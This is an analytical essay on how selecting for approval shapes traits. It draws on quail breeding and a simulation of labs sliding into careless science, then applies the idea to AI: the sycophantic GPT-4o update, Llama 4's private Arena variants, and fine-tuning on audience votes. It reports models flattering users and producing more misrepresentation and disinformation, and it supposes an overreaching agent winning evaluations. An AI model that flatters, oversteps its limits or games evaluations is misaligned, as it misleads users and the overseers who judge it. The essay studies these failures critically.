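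Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment on flour beetles in which selecting individuals for a larger population produced a smaller one in the next generation. Muir and colleagues selected Japanese quail for body weight at 43 days, housing them sixteen to a cage. They report no significant gain when birds were assigned to cages at random. When cage mates were half-siblings, the response to selection was about ten times as large, and mortality was 6.6% instead of 8.5%. Related birds carry many of the same genes, so a bird with genes for bullying tends to have neighbours that bully it, which reduces its own weight.

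Whole groups seldom live or die together in the wild. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* notes that most biologists therefore doubt that group selection explains much natural cooperation. A breeder can make groups live or die together by deciding which cages to keep, but Ellen and colleagues warn that choosing whole families increases inbreeding.

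A user's rating of an AI model resembles the record of a single hen. If a coding agent rewrites part of a shared program, the person who gave it the task may be delighted, while three colleagues spend the afternoon repairing their own work. The developer sees only the first person's rating. Users' approval can then be positively correlated with the agent's zeal, even though that zeal does more harm than good overall. To detect this, the developer would have to ask the whole team or test the agent where people will use it.

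### Laboratories that never cheat

Unlike hens' tempers, which are inherited through genes, research habits pass from supervisor to student. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argues that selection can still act on these habits because research meets Darwin's conditions: practices vary, some lead to more publications and therefore more jobs, and young researchers learn them from successful elders.

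To check that the argument holds together, they built a computer simulation of 100 laboratories. Each lab tests hypotheses, of which one new one in ten is true. A lab's power is the probability that it will recognize a true hypothesis, and its effort is the care it takes to avoid mistaking a false one for a true one. Effort runs from 1 to 100, and greater effort makes research slower. With power W and effort e, the chance that a false hypothesis tests positive is

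false-positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Every lab starts with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the conventional 5% error rate (0.8 ÷ 16 = 0.05). Labs can publish a new result only if it is positive, which exaggerates what many journals do.

The table below uses the model's formulas to compare three labs with a power of 0.8 when nobody repeats anyone else's work.

| Effort | Tests per 100 time steps | False-positive rate | Findings published per 100 time steps | Share of those findings that are false |
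|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A careless lab publishes more because it runs more tests and a larger share of them come out positive. The lab with an effort of 15 publishes about two and a half times as much as the one with 75, and most of the extra findings are false.

At the end of each time step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten at random again and lets the one with the highest accumulated score, based mainly on publications, found a new lab. The new lab copies its parent's power, effort and readiness to repeat other people's studies. Occasionally one of these values changes slightly, up or down with equal probability. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation for a million time steps and repeated each run 50 times.

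When they held power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and false findings came to dominate the published record. The whole decline in effort comes from which labs get copied, because each simulated lab keeps the effort it was founded with until it closes. No lab cheats, and none cuts corners in the hope of a reward. Lazear's method of comparing each worker with himself would show no change in any lab.

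Smaldino and McElreath's model meets all the conditions for escalation. Small random changes keep the labs different from one another, and new labs inherit almost all their traits. Each lab competes with those that exist at the time, and an extra publication helps a lab with a thousand as much as a lab with ten. Effort stopped falling only when it neared the minimum built into the model.

### Why repeating studies did not save the careful labs

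Scientists catch false findings by repeating one another's studies. Smaldino and McElreath modeled this remedy under conditions that strongly favored it. Labs could publish all their replications, each worth half as much as a new finding. If another lab failed to replicate a finding, the original lab lost 100 times what the finding had earned it. Labs began by devoting 1% of their work to replication and could evolve to do more.

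Effort still collapsed. Smaldino and McElreath then fixed the share of replications at 25% and at 50%, far above the 1% or less that they cite for psychology. This slowed the decline, but effort eventually fell to its minimum.

They found the reason in a simpler version without inheritance, in which half the labs had an effort of 75 and the other half 15. With enough replication, careful labs could score higher than careless ones on average, because the penalties fell mostly on the careless. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores of all. In the full simulation, the highest scorers start the new labs.

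This is an important exception to the arithmetic for the ten models, where a slightly negative correlation was enough to reverse the drift, because that result depended on a bell curve. When a penalty is severe but rare, the typical careless candidate can do worse than the typical careful one while the winner is still careless. An agent that ignores its limits might likewise have a poor average record yet finish first in a test with many entrants. An operator who keeps only the top scorer would then keep an agent that had exceeded its limits and avoided the penalty.

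*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of the simulation, rebuilt in another programming language from its published description. The two original researchers joined only later, to discuss the results. The new version reproduced four of the five figures examined. The mismatch in the fifth revealed a mistake in the original code, which always used a lab's initial rate of replication even after that rate had evolved. In the corrected version, replication grows until it makes up nearly all of the labs' work after about 730,000 time steps, though much of that work is careless. Once effort has fallen far enough, careless new research brings greater rewards and replication declines again. The false-positive rate still ends at about 67%, so the original conclusion holds.

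### From simulated labs to real ones

A simulation can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Smaldino and McElreath needed to show this, since an argument that failed even in an idealized world could hardly explain the real one. But the simulation can't show that real laboratories meet the assumptions, or how much of the world's bad research is due to selection. It also can't show how quickly standards would fall, because a time step doesn't correspond to any particular number of years.

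For evidence about real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of appeals for larger samples. That fits their argument, since selection for quick results could have cancelled out the appeals. An incentive effect would explain it just as well, because researchers may have understood what would get them promoted and acted accordingly. Smaldino and McElreath think the truth is probably a mixture and call the available evidence insufficient.

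Some of the assumptions are also harsher than real life. Many hiring committees do read candidates' work, and scientists gain esteem in ways other than publishing a great deal. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge this, and they did not test the full range of possible settings. They expect the result to hold wherever negative findings are harder to publish or carelessness speeds up output. The rule that the top scorer among ten labs founds the next one does not seem to matter. Kohrt and colleagues note that a later study let labs reproduce in proportion to their scores, with much the same outcome.

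That study, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, also points to ways of slowing the decline. In its modified lotteries, funders draw at random only from proposals that have passed a threshold for methodological rigour, and the benefit comes from that screening. The original simulation always copies the highest-scoring lab of the ten, because nobody inspects its methods. A developer choosing among models can screen them by examining how the model with the most approval earned it, and can then decline to release that model.

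## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: users' approval against testers' doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to GPT-4o that users liked and some of its own testers doubted. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them absurdly. The company published an explanation that week, and in November the New York Times published a fuller account, drawing on interviews with employees. The two accounts agree on the outline but differ on points that matter for the comparison with officials.

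### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually updates ChatGPT. Staff test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model for launch. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone and were meant to improve the model's use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

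A modest change in weighting can reverse which answer wins. Suppose someone asks about a hopeless business plan, and a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI's post gives no weights or scores.) If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one at about 29%, so several changes that each shifted the balance by a few points could look harmless separately but together reverse the result.

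OpenAI then tested the combined model. It generally did well on offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Experienced staff also chatted with the model, which the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests before deployment measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discourage it.

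The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and a week later it described this decision as "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

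### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. In their account, engineers created many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on users, and a version that staff came to call "HH" stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

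In its post, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" as something its A/B tests measure, but it doesn't describe a contest among finalists or say that return rates influenced the choice. The newspaper's account therefore fits the selection of one model from several much more closely than OpenAI's does, but it relies on what employees remembered or chose to tell reporters months later.

The accounts also differ about the warning, which was much clearer in the newspaper's version. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

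OpenAI and the reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe the rollback differently. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with "more balanced responses". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version was "GG", the update of late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. The flattery stayed because it came with these improvements, and aggression may have persisted in the commercial hens because it also came with a trait that was wanted.

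The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, or which version of the model made them more likely, but it does show why the consequences of the sycophantic versions went beyond a week of ridicule.

### Approval in training and in the choice of HH

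Users' approval influenced the April update twice. First, training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they liked. Later, their approval helped HH beat the other finalists in the A/B test.

To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to give every finalist the same test of sycophancy. Suppose GG endorsed 50 out of 100 bad plans, the average finalist 60 and HH 70. Training would then have added ten points, and choosing HH would have added another ten, which the breeder's equation calls the selection differential. Neither account includes such figures. They would have been useful because rejecting HH for another finalist would have helped very little if all the finalists were about as sycophantic.

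According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had weighted the exchanges users liked too heavily in training. That puts most of the blame on the first stage. Someone could still have caught the problem at the second stage, but the A/B test was badly suited to this. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained on users' ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts them, whatever else the training has done to it. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't measure flattery either, so only the testers were in a position to object.

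### Do people prefer to be flattered?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

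Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more, and in the live conversations they rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Afterward, they were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize.

The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, though. In the preprint of the same article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report instructing the non-sycophantic live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would enjoy that, and a developer would hardly consider releasing such a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

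*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones that challenged their beliefs, and they saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who see a sycophantic chatbot as unbiased are unlikely to report its sycophancy as a fault, so a developer can't count on thumbs-down ratings to reveal it.

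In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, and a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. The chatbots were unlabelled and came in random order, and participants then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A developer who released the most popular of the three would be giving the sycophantic one to everyone, including the 45% who had picked another.

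In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 participants rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for validation and recognition of their strengths. For practical advice and new perspectives, the gap was only 0.07, which could easily be chance. Users may therefore reward flattery without believing it improves the advice.

In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help only if people tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks by assigning 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none. People given the sycophantic chatbot continued to find their conversations more helpful than people given the neutral one did, and felt increasingly understood. But they were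 slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Three weeks is not very long, but these results give little reason to expect that a longer survey of satisfaction with ChatGPT would have exposed the problem.

But more flattery does not necessarily win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one OpenAI model, made by varying its instructions: an "objective" one told to put accuracy above agreement, an unmodified one, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Each of 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of these versions.

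| Version | Final accuracy when a user keeps pressing a wrong answer | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lower than all the others for respect and satisfaction |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | No significant difference from either sycophantic version |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from unmodified |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from unmodified |

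On a five-point scale, users rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the unmodified one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both. Naveed and Fain detected no gain from making the model even more sycophantic than usual. With about 50 people per version, they could easily have missed a difference of less than a quarter of a point, and a large A/B test might find one.

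If approval does level off, selection on approval would make a candid model more agreeable only up to a point. HH's victory is consistent with this, because the engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and intuition, and users may have preferred HH for those reasons rather than for its extra flattery. A/B tests and votes on public leaderboards show which model people like better, but not why.

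Users also differ in how they react to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects their comments about it. One user found it "really annoying" and could no longer trust ChatGPT's evaluations. Another defended it, pointing to someone whose mental health had improved with the validation.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, which validated users less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Thousands of users protested, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within five days, as Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) recounts.

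Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on the social network X from that week. According to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relays a report in Wired, more than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion. The posts came from people moved to write about the withdrawal, so they are weak evidence about ordinary users. Some users also had practical motives. Clubic quotes a subscriber who used GPT-4o as a partner in creative work, and notes that others had built whole working routines around it.

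OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would again remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, on 13 February. This time it did not reverse the decision, although a petition gathered more than 20,000 signatures. It justified the removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers.

Developers could still build on some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to the model. The campaign has continued, and in October 2026 one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's parameters so that people could run it themselves, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI planned to switch off the earliest API version on 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives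 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will leave the API.

Vocal users made OpenAI withdraw a sycophantic model in April and bring one back in August. Public complaints can evidently restrain a developer, but they can also keep a model in use that the developer wants to replace.

### How well the comparison with officials holds

HH showed more flattery than zeal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give the example of a user who jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it "has potential". This is ingratiation, much like the laughter of Hitler's guests. Some of the behavior OpenAI described, such as urging users towards impulsive actions, is closer to zeal, and the Model Behavior team thought HH too eager to prolong conversations. But HH was not going beyond the limits of a task it had been given. The experiments on flattering advice are therefore poor evidence about whether people will reward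 a coding agent that rewrites more than they asked it to.

OpenAI's explanation does not require the model to have sought approval. The incentives acted on people. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success, and OpenAI needed enormous sums from investors. Unlike in Germany, where the subordinates had careers to make, the one that stood to gain here was OpenAI, which selected the model.

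The biggest difference is how quickly OpenAI reversed its choice. It did so within days because users could complain publicly and the company could restore an earlier version. Kershaw's account of Nazi Germany depends on nobody being left who could complain publicly or restore an earlier arrangement. Still, the return to GG was only a partial reversal, because GG also flattered users, and it remained the default until August.

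The case is also weak evidence of escalation. Altman's remark suggests that sycophancy increased twice, first with GG and then with HH, but GPT-5 was less sycophantic. A developer that recognizes the trait and trains against it can evidently stop the escalation, even when some users want the trait back.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's clearest promise about releases was to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch.

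The promise that users could choose among several personalities is easier to verify, and OpenAI kept it. By November 2025 customers could pick styles such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Clubic reports that they could later adjust the chatbot's warmth. This moves part of the selection to individual users, so people who dislike flattery no longer have to accept the majority's taste, but it does not change how OpenAI decides what to release. If the 500 participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment are typical, about half of users would still choose a flattering chatbot.

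There is good evidence that the models improved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe GPT-5 as less validating, and a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. This doesn't prove that OpenAI now makes release decisions differently, because better training could have improved the models under the old rules. The reporters establish that OpenAI saw an urgent need for sycophancy tests and that work on them was under way, but not that a bad result has ever stopped a launch.

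The most direct proof would be a model that users preferred in an A/B test but OpenAI refused to release because of its behaviour. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds, which comes close, but the concern was overreach rather than flattery.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

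## Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena: picking the best of many variants

OpenAI tested its final candidates on its own customers, but developers can also test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In early April 2025, a few weeks before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, Meta took second place on the site's leaderboard with a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Later that month, researchers reported that the site let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score.

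### From anonymous votes to a rating

A visitor types a request and gets two answers, from "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a visitor can't simply favour a famous company. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

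Counting wins alone would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The site (which later became LMArena and is now just Arena) therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives every contestant one number for its strength and picks the numbers that best fit all the votes. On Arena's scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half their battles against each other. A 20-point lead means winning 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means winning 64%. Only the gaps between ratings matter, so a rating measures how a model compares with its rivals at the time.

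Every rating also has a standard error. For a model matched against equally strong opponents, it is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

### The Llama 4 that voters saw

In a post that Willison reproduced, a Meta executive announced at the launch of Llama 4 that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models, had scored 1417 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. But as *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out, people who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and AI researchers accused Meta of trying to manipulate the leaderboard.

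The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized this version to suit human preferences. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta explained that it had tuned the model for conversation. When the operators added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, according to a user quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

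The Llama 4 model that voters liked best won Meta some publicity, but Meta released a plainer one to the public. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, went to everyone who used ChatGPT. The Llama 4 episode is therefore weak evidence that approval decides what developers release, though it does show that Meta thought it worthwhile to tailor a model to the voters. The tailoring probably helped the model win votes, but the two versions may have differed in more than style.

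### Twenty-seven private variants

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how companies used Chatbot Arena before releasing their models. Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran 5,864 battles in which they asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta and 10 to Google. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

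These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' replies about their identity. For seven of Meta's 27 variants, only one to four replies identified the model. Other companies also build models from Llama, and replies from two of Nvidia's variants mentioned Llama.

Some of the variants answered in very different styles. One, called kronus, answered, "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, called spider, praised the question as "very direct and refreshing", explained at length how Meta had trained it and invited the user to ask something else. Singh and colleagues don't identify either as the version that Meta entered in April.

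A developer could withdraw a private variant without publishing its score. Singh and colleagues argue that this allowed companies to enter many variants and publish only the best result. They had no access to the private scores, so they can't show that Meta picked its top scorer. Instead, they tested the strategy with models from Cohere, where many of them worked. Two identical copies of one model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between, but that 17-point gap is well within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, although the margins of error still overlap slightly.

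### The winner's curse, and what it leaves out

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300 and a standard error of 10 points. By the same bell-curve calculation as for the best of ten models, the highest of the 27 measured ratings will on average be 2.0 standard errors too high, so the developer will publish a rating of about 1320 for a model whose true rating is 1300.

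Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. The curse misleads leaderboard readers, but it doesn't change the quality of the model users get, because all 27 variants are equally good.

The result is different if the variants' true ratings differ. Suppose those ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same standard error of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 points, and the winner will appear about 45 points better than average. Luck accounts for a fifth of the variance (100 out of 500), and so for a fifth of the lead. Suppose also that voters like chatty answers, and that chattiness correlates at 0.3 with a variant's true rating.

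| | 27 equally good variants | 27 variants that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | 20 points | 45 points |
| Part due to luck | 20 points | 9 points |
| Part that is real | 0 points | 36 points |
| Winner's extra chattiness | none | 0.54 standard deviations |

In either case, collecting new votes after the release would show how much of the winner's score was luck, but the winner would still be just as chatty. Breeders would call the 0.54 a selection differential.

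### The operators' reply

Arena disputed the study, saying that any developer could test variants if the site had room and that it had published its testing policy in March 2024. It also said that, in its own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical variants raised the score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and that the advantage vanishes as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues estimated 17.7 points, but their approximation runs high. An exact calculation with their standard error gives about 14, so the two sides differ little on how much luck alone raises the score.

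The larger dispute is about variants that differ from one another. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 20 such variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same article gives about 100 points for only ten. Arena objected that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. The criticism is fair, because nobody outside the companies knows how much their private variants differ.

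The operators also argued that real differences between variants are not a problem. "Helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job", they wrote in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. This is right to the extent that votes measure quality. But a developer who keeps the winning variant also keeps any habits that helped it win votes.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, a score earned before a model's release stays preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that offers early access on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. But developers may still test many variants and withdraw the ones they don't want, which Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to forbid.

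The fresh votes address the winner's curse and the written promise addresses entries like Meta's, but developers can still select for traits that voters like. The promise may make this selection matter more, because a developer that reaches second place with a chatty model must now release it to the public.

### Which traits won votes

*Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to separate an answer's style from its substance. It adjusted the Bradley-Terry calculation for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. A model then gets credit only for the wins that these differences don't explain.

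Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains the equivalent of about 43 rating points, twice what the best of 27 equal variants would gain by luck.

The adjustment changed the ranking considerably, although the top two models kept their places.

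| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank after adjusting for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Some of this may be overcorrection. A longer answer can be better because it explains its reasoning, and LMSYS acknowledges that its method can't separate useful length from padding. That would require showing voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer at random.

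There is less evidence about warmth and agreement. Arena later observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and it also introduced an adjustment for sentiment. Emojis are evidently not essential, because according to Willison, OpenAI's March 2025 update to GPT-4o also reached second place with "fewer emojis". Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that many voters would reward agreement, but the participants were not voting on Arena.

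Length is the trait closest to zeal. A visitor who asks a simple question and receives an essay gets more than he asked for, and the model's developer might expect him to like the extra material. But an overlong answer takes him only a little more time to read, while an overzealous agent can delete files. Arena began ranking agents in June 2026, using signals such as how often users express disapproval or try again. In October, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added an Alignment Index that counts unauthorized actions, among other failures, so a developer that selects on that index would be selecting against overreach.

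### A promotion board for models?

Like a promotion board, Arena compares candidates and publishes the result. Singh and colleagues note that a clear lead on a leaderboard can sway a developer choosing between versions of similar quality. But Arena's voters don't appoint anyone. They see a few answers, have no responsibility for what the winner does later, and may want different things from the people who will use it. For example, in a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A military promotion board would also know an officer's record, including his failures, whereas a developer could test 27 variants on Arena and publish only the best result.

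Escalation would also require the winners to influence later models. Most simply, a developer could build its next model on the winning variant, but the evidence about Llama 4 doesn't show whether Meta did this. Outside developers could build only on the version that came 32nd.

Winners can also influence later models through training data. Arena gives developers conversations from tests of their unreleased models to help them improve those models. To estimate how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data from Arena battles. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. The share of wins rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%,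 respectively.

Arena objected that another AI model had judged these answers, so the experiment didn't measure how people would vote. Some of the gain may also come from repeated prompts, since about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. Still, the experiment suggests that training on Arena's conversations makes a model better at answering Arena's visitors without making it more knowledgeable.

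Developers receive conversations from Arena even when their models lose, but Arena shows leading models more often, so their developers can collect more. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, respectively, while 83 models whose parameters anyone can download received a combined 29.7%.

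## Fine-tuning on what audiences preferred: the Moloch's Bargain experiment

Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena's conversations made it better at answering Arena's visitors, but they didn't test whether it also became less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this in models trained to win over shoppers, voters and social media users. Most of the harmful content they looked for became more common, usually by a little. Their title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, in which the ancient god stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something valuable to keep up.

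### Keeping the pitch that won

El and Zou used two models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from Meta. Each model wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements based on the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasively but stay faithful to the source.

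GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the audience by playing 20 personas. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, the personas came from a dataset of characters in popular films and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

In rejection fine-tuning, the model first writes two pitches for the same product, each preceded by some reasoning that the audience doesn't see. Every persona then picks the product it would buy. El and Zou keep the pitch that the majority preferred, together with its reasoning, and throw the other away. They then adjust the model's parameters to maximize

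average of log P(preferred pitch and its reasoning, given the product)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to that text. The votes matter only because they decide what the model imitates, so this is selection among outputs. The instructions do mention attracting customers or getting likes, which might act as an incentive, but the untrained model had the same instructions, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

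El and Zou also tried a method they call text feedback, in which the model learns both to imitate the winning pitch and to predict what each persona wrote about the two pitches. These comments can show which part of a pitch was persuasive, which a vote on the whole pitch cannot. Rejection fine-tuning is the cleaner test of selection because it doesn't give the model this extra information.

Keeping the better of two pitches is fairly mild selection. On a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

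### What the models gained and what else changed

After training, each model competed against its untrained version for the audience's votes. GPT-4o then answered yes-or-no questions about every message to flag five kinds of content. In the table's win-rate column, the first figure is for rejection fine-tuning and the second is for text feedback.

| Flagged content | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Flagged before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
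|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.1%, 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 56.3%, 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Elections: populism | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 52.4%, 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
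| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.2%, 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
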